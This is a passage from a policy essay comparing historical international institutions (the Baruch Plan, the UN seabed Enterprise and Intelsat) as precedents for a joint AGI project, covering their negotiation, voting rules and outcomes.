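The bomb also made up for the troops the United States was bringing home from Europe. And international control would have exposed how weak the American arsenal was. It held only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

The United States was unwilling to share its atomic technology even with Britain, its wartime partner. In April 1946, two months before Baruch's speech, Truman told the British that an agreement on "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, not help with building plants. According to Wu, the Atomic Energy Act passed later that year would have made such help illegal. Baruch had also assured the Senate that he would enter no agreement without Congress's consent, so Congress could have blocked the plan even if Stalin had accepted it.

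Stalin had little reason to accept the plan. He had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and thought he could catch up. The plan would have stopped his programme while the Americans still had theirs. He also did not depend on the Authority for knowledge. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on secrets from inside the American project, and the Soviet secret police had printed 30,000 translated copies of the US government's published account of how it built the bomb.

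Inspection was dangerous for Stalin. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also have served as a list of targets, at a time when several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Foreign inspectors might also have weakened the regime's control at home. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a general obstacle, since a scheme open enough to reassure one side may reveal too much for the other to feel safe. They find it hard to imagine any form of monitoring that would have satisfied both sides.

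The Soviet government also expected to lose any vote at the UN. According to a history from the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, the Soviets insisted in December 1945 that the new commission report to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly. A Soviet physicist who advised their delegation predicted that the controlling body would in practice be American. The votes of 10–0 and 40–6 give his prediction some support.

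### Was the offer sincere, and could any terms have worked?

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were, and some were probably more sincere than others. Few doubt the consultants' sincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians consider Baruch weakly committed at best, and happy to have no deal if he could not get his own. They also cite a harsher view, from a book by Shane Maddock, that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Truman seems to have been interested at first, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not stop Soviet expansion.

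The Soviet side was probably no more sincere. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Wu criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, which suggests that there was some room for a deal on better terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think there was very little, because there were so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have been enough. In their view, success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, roughly equal military power, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

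Their case is stronger because Washington could not accept the terms most likely to satisfy Moscow, which were early American disarmament and few inspectors. But historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and no one tried Bohr's idea of negotiating before either country had a bomb.

### Testing the lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for people who want to govern powerful technologies such as AI. The most encouraging is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy if the technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946, for example, even Groves, who wanted the United States to have the biggest and best arsenal if anyone had one, signed the Acheson committee's letter recommending the consultants' report. The appeals that AI company leaders made in September 2026 could therefore become policy,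 even if they seem strange.

Another lesson is that hard-headed officials can be crucial supporters but may not stay loyal. This was true of Baruch and Truman, but idealists changed their minds too. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had done more than almost anyone to shape the plan, was asking the United States to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for support among officials about to leave office. Their example is Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who argued for international control just before he retired, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

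Agreement is difficult even in a favourable political climate, and it would probably be harder still for AI. The same paper points out that governments owned nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas companies are building AI. Nuclear work is also easier to detect. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, but there may be no such demonstration for AI in time. A country gains little from more bombs once it can strike back after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests. A government that joined before anybody had built AGI would also be giving up the hope of a decisive advantage, which may be easier than giving up weapons it already has.

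The 1946 plan is good evidence for Bostrom's objection about consent, but only for a project meant to be a monopoly. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, but they could not go ahead without the Soviet Union because the Authority was supposed to be a monopoly, and a Soviet bomb would have defeated its purpose. A coalition willing to live with a rival would not have needed Soviet consent, though it would not have prevented the arms race either.

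The Authority never operated a plant, so nobody found out whether it could compete, though its designers thought it had to. Baruch told the commission that the Authority must lead the world in atomic knowledge, or it would not understand the technology well enough to detect misuse.

### What came afterwards

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and Britain tested its first bomb that October. The IAEA followed in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, to inspect nuclear facilities and promote peaceful uses of the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, by which time France and China also had the bomb.

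Under the treaty, five countries may keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. This is close to the system of national plants and international inspectors that the consultants had considered hopeless. It has worked better than they expected, since only a handful of other countries have built nuclear weapons. But it did not stop the American and Soviet arms race, which was their main concern.

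Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on the episode's lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The IAEA, now a common model for AI proposals, was easier for the leading powers to accept because it let them keep their weapons and plants.

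## The Enterprise: a UN treaty body designed to mine the seabed

States never set up the atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946, but in 1982 more than a hundred of them signed a treaty creating the Enterprise, an international body to mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Enterprise is the commercial arm of the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining there. It was meant to compete with mining companies, using money and technology from those companies' home countries. This design makes it probably the closest precedent for an AGI project open to every state, although as of 2026 it has a staff of two and has never mined anything.

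Companies are most interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Huge numbers of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### Twenty-four years from declaration to treaty

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, urged the General Assembly to put the deep seabed under international control before the most advanced countries divided it up. On 17 December 1970 the Assembly declared the area and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". No country could own them, and everyone should benefit from them.

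The declaration left open who would do the mining. In 1969 the UN secretary-general had suggested that an international agency could mine with its own staff, hire contractors, sell licences or form joint ventures, and that it might need about $100 million to start. The International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002) traces the idea of a separate mining body to 1971, when thirteen Latin American and Caribbean countries proposed one and named it the Enterprise.

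Many developing countries wanted the Enterprise to control all the mining, while industrial countries wanted the Authority to license companies. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed that the Enterprise and companies should both mine, and offered American help with the Enterprise's finance and technology. The final treaty followed this "parallel system", but negotiators took another six years to finish it. By then Ronald Reagan was president and the United States no longer wanted the deal.

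The conference adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. The Convention opened for signature on 10 December 1982 and took effect on 16 November 1994, a year after the sixtieth state ratified it.

### The original design

The Enterprise would get its mine sites from its competitors, without paying to survey them. A company that wanted to mine had to survey an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and give the Authority its data on both. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company could apply to mine the other. Since the company did not know which part it would keep, it had reason to divide the area fairly.

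The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* required member states to fund the Enterprise's first mine and the transport, processing and sale of its metals. Members would lend half the money without interest and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing of the other half. Each member's share followed the scale for the UN's regular budget, of which the United States then paid 25%. If every UN member had joined and the first mine had cost $1 billion, the United States would have lent the Enterprise $125 million without interest and guaranteed another $125 million of its debts.

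To get a contract, a company also had to promise to let the Enterprise use its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not find an equivalent on the open market. This promise lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The Enterprise had other advantages over its competitors. It could keep all its income for up to ten years after it began commercial production, while companies had to pay the Authority a share of theirs, and it could negotiate tax exemptions with its host countries. The Convention also limited total production from the seabed to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

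The statute was designed to keep politics out of daily business. A board of fifteen would decide by simple majority, taking no instructions from governments and weighing only commercial considerations. However, the Authority's Council would have to approve every mining project and the total amount of borrowing, which a competitor could decide in its own boardroom. The Authority's Assembly, where each member state has one vote, would elect both the board and the director general.

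### Why the industrial states refused

The Reagan administration objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the production limits and the United States' weak position in the Council. It also disliked a clause that let a later conference change the mining rules and bind the United States to changes it had voted against. Britain and West Germany refused to sign too. France and Japan signed but did not ratify.

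An American mining company would have had to survey a site for the Enterprise, its competitor, and offer it technology, while the US government lent the Enterprise money. The United States would have had one vote in the Assembly and no guaranteed seat on the Council.

The United States also had a good alternative to the treaty. In 1980 Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let American companies explore and mine in international waters. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, describes the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, issued four exploration licences in 1984. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan had passed similar laws by 1982, and these countries agreed to avoid overlapping claims.

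The United States could also benefit from much of the rest of the treaty without joining. The Convention covers navigation and fishing as well as mining, and its negotiators had hoped that countries would accept the mining rules to get the other rules. But in 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, as existing international law.

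### What the 1994 Agreement took away

By 1990 the Convention was approaching the sixty ratifications it needed, almost all of them from developing countries. If it took effect unchanged, its members would have to finance a mine without most of the world's richest economies. That July the UN secretary-general opened informal talks to address what the UN describes as difficulties that mainly industrialised countries had with the mining rules. The talks ran to fifteen meetings, and the General Assembly adopted an Implementation Agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention took effect.

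| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First mine | The Enterprise could mine alone | It must start with a joint venture |
| Money | Members lend half and guarantee the rest | Members need not fund any mine |
| Technology | Companies must offer it on commercial terms | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it from partners |
| Staff | Its own board, director general and staff | The Authority's secretariat does its work until the Council makes it independent |
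| Obligations | Some privileges that companies lack | The same obligations as other contractors |
| Production limits | Yes | No |
| Voting in the Council | No guaranteed seat for the United States | A seat for the largest economy; small groups of states can block decisions |

The Agreement kept the rule that companies hand over a surveyed site, so the Enterprise still had a claim to some seabed but no longer had the means to mine it.

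These changes persuaded most of the states that had stayed out to join. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. President Bill Clinton signed the Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either. The US has still not joined, even though it got most of the changes it wanted. A future AGI treaty could face the same problem, because American negotiators cannot promise the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve a treaty.

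### The Enterprise in 2026

The Enterprise has no mine and no ships, and it still operates inside the secretariat of the International Seabed Authority. Its only staff are an interim director general, Eden Charles, and one research assistant, according to the Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). In the year to May 2026, Charles commented on draft mining rules, followed metal prices, spoke at conferences and began drafting internal rules for a future, independent Enterprise.

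Charles also looked for a joint-venture partner. The partner would bring capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, and the Enterprise would bring its reserved areas. He presented a draft agreement to contractors in Goa in September 2025, and two months later he met a private contractor in Florida who was interested in further talks. By May 2026 he was reporting "very encouraging discussions" with an unnamed organisation, though these had not yet become negotiations. Two earlier proposals, from the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals in 2012 and the Polish government in 2018, never led to a joint venture.

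The 1994 rules make it hard for the Enterprise to get started. The Council considers making it independent only when it receives an application for a joint venture or approves someone else's mine. The Council must also decide whether the joint venture follows "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither treaty defines. Some possible partners hesitate because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. Charles and one assistant have to prepare the mining business until a partner applies.

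The Authority adopted its first exploration rules in 2000 and has since approved 32 exploration contracts, but it has been working on the mining rules for more than a decade. In July 2026 its Council was negotiating from the third version of a consolidated draft, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Some members want to finish quickly, while others are among the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about deep-sea life. These countries may see the delay as a success, so it is not simply evidence of inefficiency.

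The Enterprise has first claim on the reserved areas, but it has no money and so can do little with that claim. On 8 September 2025 the company Impossible Metals Bahrain applied to explore some of these areas, and Charles replied the next day that he had no objection.

Counting from the first proposal, as in the other cases, the Enterprise has taken 55 years and still does not do what its founders wanted.

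### American licences since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Soon afterwards The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to NOAA under the 1980 law through a new American subsidiary. At least six other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that if NOAA approved every application for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, American licences there would cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has set aside for mining. Some of the claims overlap one another, and about 80,000 square kilometres overlap areas reserved for the Enterprise. Charles told the Council in July that Pardo and the others who wrote the common heritage into law would be "turning in their graves" if those areas were compromised.

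In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company did so the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). NOAA found the application contained all the required information and opened it to public comment in an August notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

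NOAA must next certify that the company has the money, skills and plans to do the work. It expected to decide by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Even if certified, the company could not start mining until after an environmental review and another round of public comments. The Metals Company expects to finish the process in early 2027. NOAA's Erik Noble was more cautious, promising a first mining permit within twelve months at an industry conference in Japan (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

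NOAA has already certified a separate, exploration-only application from the company that covers about 122,000 square kilometres (The Metals Company, *NOAA Certifies TMC USA's USA B Exploration License Application*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

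The Metals Company has been able to pursue an American permit without losing its place in the international system. Two of its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority for some of the same seabed. In July 2025 the Authority began to investigate whether they were breaking those contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal, which on 18 July 2026 ordered it to give them the information they had requested about the inquiry, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). Later that month the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract, though several members stressed that this did not prejudge the inquiry.

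The American route has legal risks. The Authority and the European Commission dispute the US government's right to license mining in international waters. The Metals Company may also need processing plants overseas, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Those could be in countries that belong to the Authority, and a court there might not accept that the company owns the metal.

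### The advantage of waiting

The states with mining technology could wait. They passed their own laws, coordinated their claims and left the Enterprise without its largest lenders. The developing countries had enough votes to adopt the Convention and enough ratifications to bring it into force, but they lacked capital and mining equipment. Twelve years after the signing, they gave up most of what made the Enterprise a serious competitor so that richer states would join. The United States had more to gain by staying out than by joining, and it could then keep its 1980 law in reserve until a president wanted to use it.

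A global AGI project would give the leading countries even more reason to wait. The Authority can offer miners a widely recognised right to a piece of seabed, which matters to banks and buyers. An AI company that trains a model on its own chips needs no such recognition. The nodules also didn't change during the seabed negotiations, whereas AI companies would keep improving their models, so the leaders might be able to demand better terms each year.

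This precedent is less discouraging for a small coalition. The Enterprise's designers wanted every state to take part and the richest to pay the most, regardless of what those states would get in return. A coalition could instead give its main funders more votes or a larger share of the profits from the start, though it would lose some of the fairness that makes a global project attractive.

### Did the Enterprise fail because seabed mining did not pay?

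A simpler explanation for why the Enterprise has never mined anything is that nobody else has mined the deep seabed commercially either. In the 1970s many people expected mining to begin within about a decade, but metal prices fell and the technology proved difficult. Since 1980 American companies have had a legal route to mining that is free from the Enterprise and its privileges, but they have not mined under it. Holders gave up two of the four 1984 licences, and Lockheed Martin still has the other two but has not started production.

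Demand still looks uneven. On 19 November 2026 the US government auctioned two large areas of its own seabed off American Samoa. Only one company bid, and it paid the minimum price of $3 million for each (Van Dyke, 2026, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*). The auction is weak evidence about demand in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, where the nodules contain more valuable metal. The Authority's contractors have spent much less than they planned, which they blame on the lack of mining rules. Companies have an interest in blaming a regulator, but few would invest heavily in a mine before knowing what royalties they would owe.

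Seabed mining's poor profit prospects make the Enterprise much weaker evidence that treaty bodies cannot compete, since it never ran a mine or faced a rival. They also make it weaker evidence that treaty bodies are slow, because nobody had much reason to hurry after the early 1980s. But the negotiations took nine years, from 1973 to 1982, when many governments still thought the nodules would soon be valuable.

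The case remains fairly strong evidence about consent. The United States rejected the 1982 terms because it did not want to finance and equip a competitor to its own companies, and it would have objected whether or not nodules were profitable. Low profits may even have made agreement easier in 1994, because the developing countries were giving up privileges in an industry that did not yet exist. They would probably have fought harder to keep a share of something as valuable as AGI.

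## Intelsat: a shared satellite system under American control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave the United States, which had the best technology, 61% of the votes. The 1982 seabed treaty, by contrast, would have made rich countries pay for a company they did not control. Intelsat's founders signed the first agreements in August 1964. It launched a satellite eight months later and had global coverage by July 1969. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar call Intelsat "proof of concept" that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

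### A company before a treaty

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system on 25 May 1961, in the speech where he also promised a moon landing. The Soviet Union had put the first man in space six weeks earlier. The United States was losing the space race, but it led in communications satellites, so they offered a quick victory.

AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had already told regulators in 1960 that it planned a global satellite system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so the system would have needed many of them, and ground stations expensive enough to deter poorer countries. Most of the profitable traffic was between America and Europe anyway. But the US government wanted to reach developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and it didn't want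 a private monopoly negotiating with foreign powers.

Congress responded with the Communications Satellite Act, which Kennedy signed on 31 August 1962. The Act made it national policy to build the system with other countries, and it created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under federal regulation, to represent the United States. Telephone companies and other carriers could buy half of COMSAT's shares, and the public bought the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the US president appointed three. AT&T, which had lost its chance to own a global system, held about 2.9 million of COMSAT's 10 million shares at the end of 1972, according to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history.

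Governments might try something similar with AI companies, which would settle the ownership question that Brundage leaves open. But Congress acted before AT&T had a working global network. Today's AI companies already have a product, customers, and investors who expect a return, so a minority stake in a joint project would look much less generous to them.

### Why the United States wanted partners

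The United States did not need its partners' money. COMSAT's first share issue, in June 1964, sold out in a day and raised about $196 million. The agreement that followed put the cost of developing and building the satellite system at $200 million.

The United States didn't need other countries' technology either. In its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome that February, the US State Department noted that no other country had launched a communications satellite. It expected European countries to need several years to launch one on their own rockets, and many years to build a system that could compete.

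The United States needed foreign partners. A satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France, and the French government had to build it or let someone else do so. Satellites also needed their own radio frequencies, which countries allocated in an international body where each had one vote. And a system that Washington imposed on other countries would have been poor propaganda. Grosselin, in the *Space Force Journal*, concludes that three successive administrations put cooperation, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit.

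American officials considered keeping Europeans as customers. The Rome paper observed that renting them channels would be simpler to negotiate and would leave the United States with the most control. But Britain had recently indicated that it might invest, which revived interest elsewhere in Europe, and the State Department was willing to accept investors if they did not delay the satellites. Kratsios's 2026 offer of American AI exports was similar to the option of renting channels.

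AI gives the leading country less reason to share than satellites did. A company can train a model at home and sell it to millions of people there without a foreign government building anything. But MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC are currently irreplaceable. This gives the allies leverage, but so far the United States has been able to buy what they make without offering them a share in its models.

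The Europeans had little choice but to join. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology and decided to get the best terms they could. US policy later made it harder for them to leave. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) set out how agencies could refuse to supply satellite technology or launches for projects that conflicted with the single global system. The White House had issued the first version in September 1965, a year after the Europeans signed, so the policy helps explain why they stayed but not why they joined.

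The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. The United States had invited it to talks several times, but had also decided not to let Soviet reluctance slow the project. When the two sides met in Geneva in June 1964, the Soviet delegates complained that basing control on telephone traffic gave the Americans a majority. According to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The disagreement did not stop Intelsat because, unlike the atomic authority proposed in 1946, it could work without the Soviet Union.

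### Who could block what

Intelsat used weighted voting. Each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to and from places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

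MacAskill and Hadshar give the starting American share as 60.1%. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%. The difference matters because the United States was supposed to keep its majority however many countries joined. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, so the founders' quotas, which shrank in proportion, could fall to no less than 83% of their original size. An American share of 61.0% could therefore fall to 50.63%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that MacAskill and Hadshar report. A share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, which is short of a majority.

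The fifteen European founders, including the Vatican, together held 30.5%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the other twelve shared 9.9%. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%.

A committee of members' representatives governed the system. It had to try for unanimity, and usually achieved it. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could win a vote alone. But the committee could meet only if other members with at least 8.5 votes between them attended.

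On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States initially held 61 of the 100 votes, so a decision needed 73.5. The other members had only 39, which gave the United States a veto, but it also needed 12.5 votes from them. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5. The remaining 4 had to come from Europe, where Britain, France or West Germany could each provide them alone.

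Europe could therefore block an important decision only if it stayed almost united. Opponents needed more than 26.5 votes (39 − 12.5) to block it, and Europe had 30.5. If any of its three largest members sided with the Americans, the rest would need votes from outside Europe.

For four of the fourteen matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. These were the choice of satellites for the basic global system and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the first satellites and that system working. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with the United States they could overrule all of Europe. The Americans had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight.

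| Type of decision | Votes needed besides the American 61 | Who could block it, apart from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | None | Nobody, once enough members attended |
| Fourteen important matters | 12.5 | Members with more than 26.5 votes, such as a nearly united Europe |
| Four of these, after 60 days | 8.5 | Members with more than 30.5 votes, such as all of Europe plus Canada, Australia or Japan |

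Europe's position also weakened as other countries joined, because the founders' quotas shrank while the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed fixed. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle gather 12.5 extra votes without any from Europe. The United States lost votes too, but it kept its majority and its veto.

This system let the United States act quickly while giving its allies some influence over the most expensive decisions. The 60-day rule is a particularly useful precedent for an AGI coalition because it limited how long a minority could delay the work but did not take away the minority's votes entirely.

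### COMSAT as manager

The committee set policy, and COMSAT managed the system. COMSAT recommended satellite designs, prepared budgets, chose contractors and ran the satellites, but it needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000. It also held the American seat on the committee, which carried 61% of the votes.

The agreement required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, it had to try to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. This protected Intelsat from having to buy worse satellites for political reasons, but it favoured the country with the strongest industry. By the early 1970s, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

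Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the shared system without paying royalties, except those related to rockets or launches. The United States kept to itself the technology its allies would have needed most to leave and build their own system.

### A quick deal and a slow one

The first agreements took about two years to negotiate, counting from the first discussions with Britain and Canada in September 1962. Most of the serious bargaining happened in the roughly six months after the Rome meeting in February 1964. Delegates from 18 countries settled the text in Washington between 21 and 24 July, according to a note on President Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Agreements*.

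The small number of parties helped. Within a month of the 1962 Act, the American government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays at the UN, and that poorer countries would demand one vote each.

The Europeans reduced the number further by negotiating as a bloc. MacAskill and Hadshar think this suited the United States overall because it saved time, but COMSAT resisted it. In March 1964, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that the company wanted to deal with countries separately and that its insistence irritated the Europeans.

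The agreement was also easy to bring into force because it needed the unconditional signatures of only two governments. It took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. The Law of the Sea Convention, by contrast, needed sixty ratifications and took effect almost twelve years after it opened.

But the parties moved quickly mainly because they postponed their biggest disagreement. The Europeans wanted to be sure that the Americans would not control the system forever. The State Department expected to have to promise them something about the permanent arrangements in return for COMSAT managing the interim ones. It also thought American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, when the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. So the 1964 agreement gave the Americans control immediately and obliged them to call a conference on a permanent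 replacement, which was supposed to take effect by 1 January 1970.

That conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, and nearly all of Intelsat's 68 members attended. The replacement took effect in February 1973, about three years late.

| | Interim agreements | Definitive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| First talks | September 1962 | February 1969 |
| Text agreed | July 1964 | May 1971 |
| In force | 20 August 1964 | 12 February 1973 |
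| Approvals needed | 2 governments | 54 of 80 governments |
| American votes | 61%, with a floor just above 50% | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

*INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US government briefing paper, shows that the United States wanted to keep COMSAT as manager, at least for the time being, and to have an assembly of "low key importance". The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) instead made the Assembly of Parties the organisation's "principal organ", with one vote for each country and a two-thirds majority for matters of substance. The United States still got part of what it wanted, because on general policy the Assembly could mostly only give opinions and recommendations.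 A separate board, with votes based on investment, handled the business.

The slow negotiations did little harm to the satellite programme. The interim agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it, so COMSAT kept ordering and launching satellites. It put the first of a much larger generation into service in March 1971, before the delegates had agreed a text. An AGI coalition could copy this arrangement by starting work under a short agreement between a few governments. It could then train a model before settling every question about votes and profits.

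### From Early Bird to privatisation

COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before Intelsat existed. The satellite, Early Bird, was launched on 6 April 1965 and increased telephone capacity across the Atlantic by nearly two thirds. Its orbit matched the Earth's rotation, keeping it above the same place, so a few such satellites could cover the world.

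Intelsat achieved full coverage later than planned. The 1964 agreement aimed for the latter part of 1967, but when COMSAT ordered the satellites for the global system in June 1966, it expected the first launch only in 1968. The rocket for that launch veered off course, and the safety officer destroyed it. Only five of the eight satellites in the series entered regular service. Intelsat completed its coverage on 1 July 1969, when it began service over the Indian Ocean with a satellite moved from the Pacific. People around the world watched the moon landing live through the system 19 days later.

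The effort took eight years from Kennedy's speech and nearly five from the signing of the agreements. It finished about a year and a half late, but was very fast compared with the Enterprise.

It is harder to judge whether Intelsat could compete, because for years it faced little competition. Forethought says Intelsat had a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. American officials pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new undersea cables where both were practicable. Intersputnik, the Soviet rival, appeared only in 1971 and stayed small. Its founding agreement promised respect for the sovereignty and equality of states, whereas Intelsat weighted its members' votes, but equal status attracted few of Intelsat's customers.

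Intelsat's serious competition came from its own members. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, the United States followed in 1974, and European countries had a regional system working by the early 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Intelsat could not cut prices only where it had rivals, because its rules required the same charges for everyone. Developing countries benefited from the lower prices, but rich ones had less reason to support Intelsat, especially after the Cold War ended. Its members privatised it in 2001.

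### How much Intelsat proves

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a joint AGI project is possible and can benefit both the United States and its allies. They do not argue that countries should build AGI jointly, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN. Intelsat supports their argument on several points. The United States had the best alternative to a shared system, but it chose to share ownership when its partners had almost no means of forcing it to. The countries reached an agreement quickly, and the satellites worked. The United States later kept its promise to renegotiate, even though it lost its majority as a result.

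However, the members shared ownership of Intelsat much more than they shared the work of building it. American companies designed the early satellites, NASA launched them and COMSAT managed them. The other founders bought shares in a project that was already under way, and the agreement required them to pay part of what COMSAT had spent before they joined. This shows that a leader can bring in investors without slowing down. It is weak evidence about whether scientists and officials from many countries could develop a frontier technology together, which is what people usually imagine when they propose an international AGI project. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" could avoid the difficulty of joint development by hiring an existing company, but the allies would then depend heavily on that company's honesty and competence.

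The project was also small. In today's money, $200 million in 1964 is about $2 billion, a fifth of Belfield's low estimate for a single future training run. Intelsat's members could decline to pay for overspending and take a smaller quota instead. Few of them were risking much, so they could accept the Americans making most of the decisions.

Military use would be a bigger problem for AGI than it was for satellites. In early 1964 the Pentagon hoped to use part of the capacity of COMSAT's satellites. The Europeans considered this a "political non-starter", according to Chayes, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military. The United States eventually built separate military satellites, and the 1971 agreement barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes. This separation was fairly easy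 because an army could have its own satellites. A general AI model that can do research and write software can also plan attacks and break into computers, so members would have to control how each member used it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this makes sharing harder. They suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, or perhaps using AI to monitor how members use the models.

The bargain that allowed Intelsat to be set up quickly may not work for AGI either. In the 1960s both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States could take control early and the Europeans could expect better terms later. The early choices mattered but did not give the United States permanent power over its partners. If the first country to build AGI can use it to extend its lead, it will have less reason to give up votes afterwards, and its allies will have less power to make it keep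 a promise to renegotiate. The allies would need safeguards in the first agreement, such as a share of control over the model weights, and negotiating those could take much of the time that an interim deal is supposed to save.

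## CERN and ITER: how fast treaty-based science projects move

Intelsat's members jointly owned a satellite system that American companies mostly built. Governments have tried to build large machines together in two other treaty projects. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

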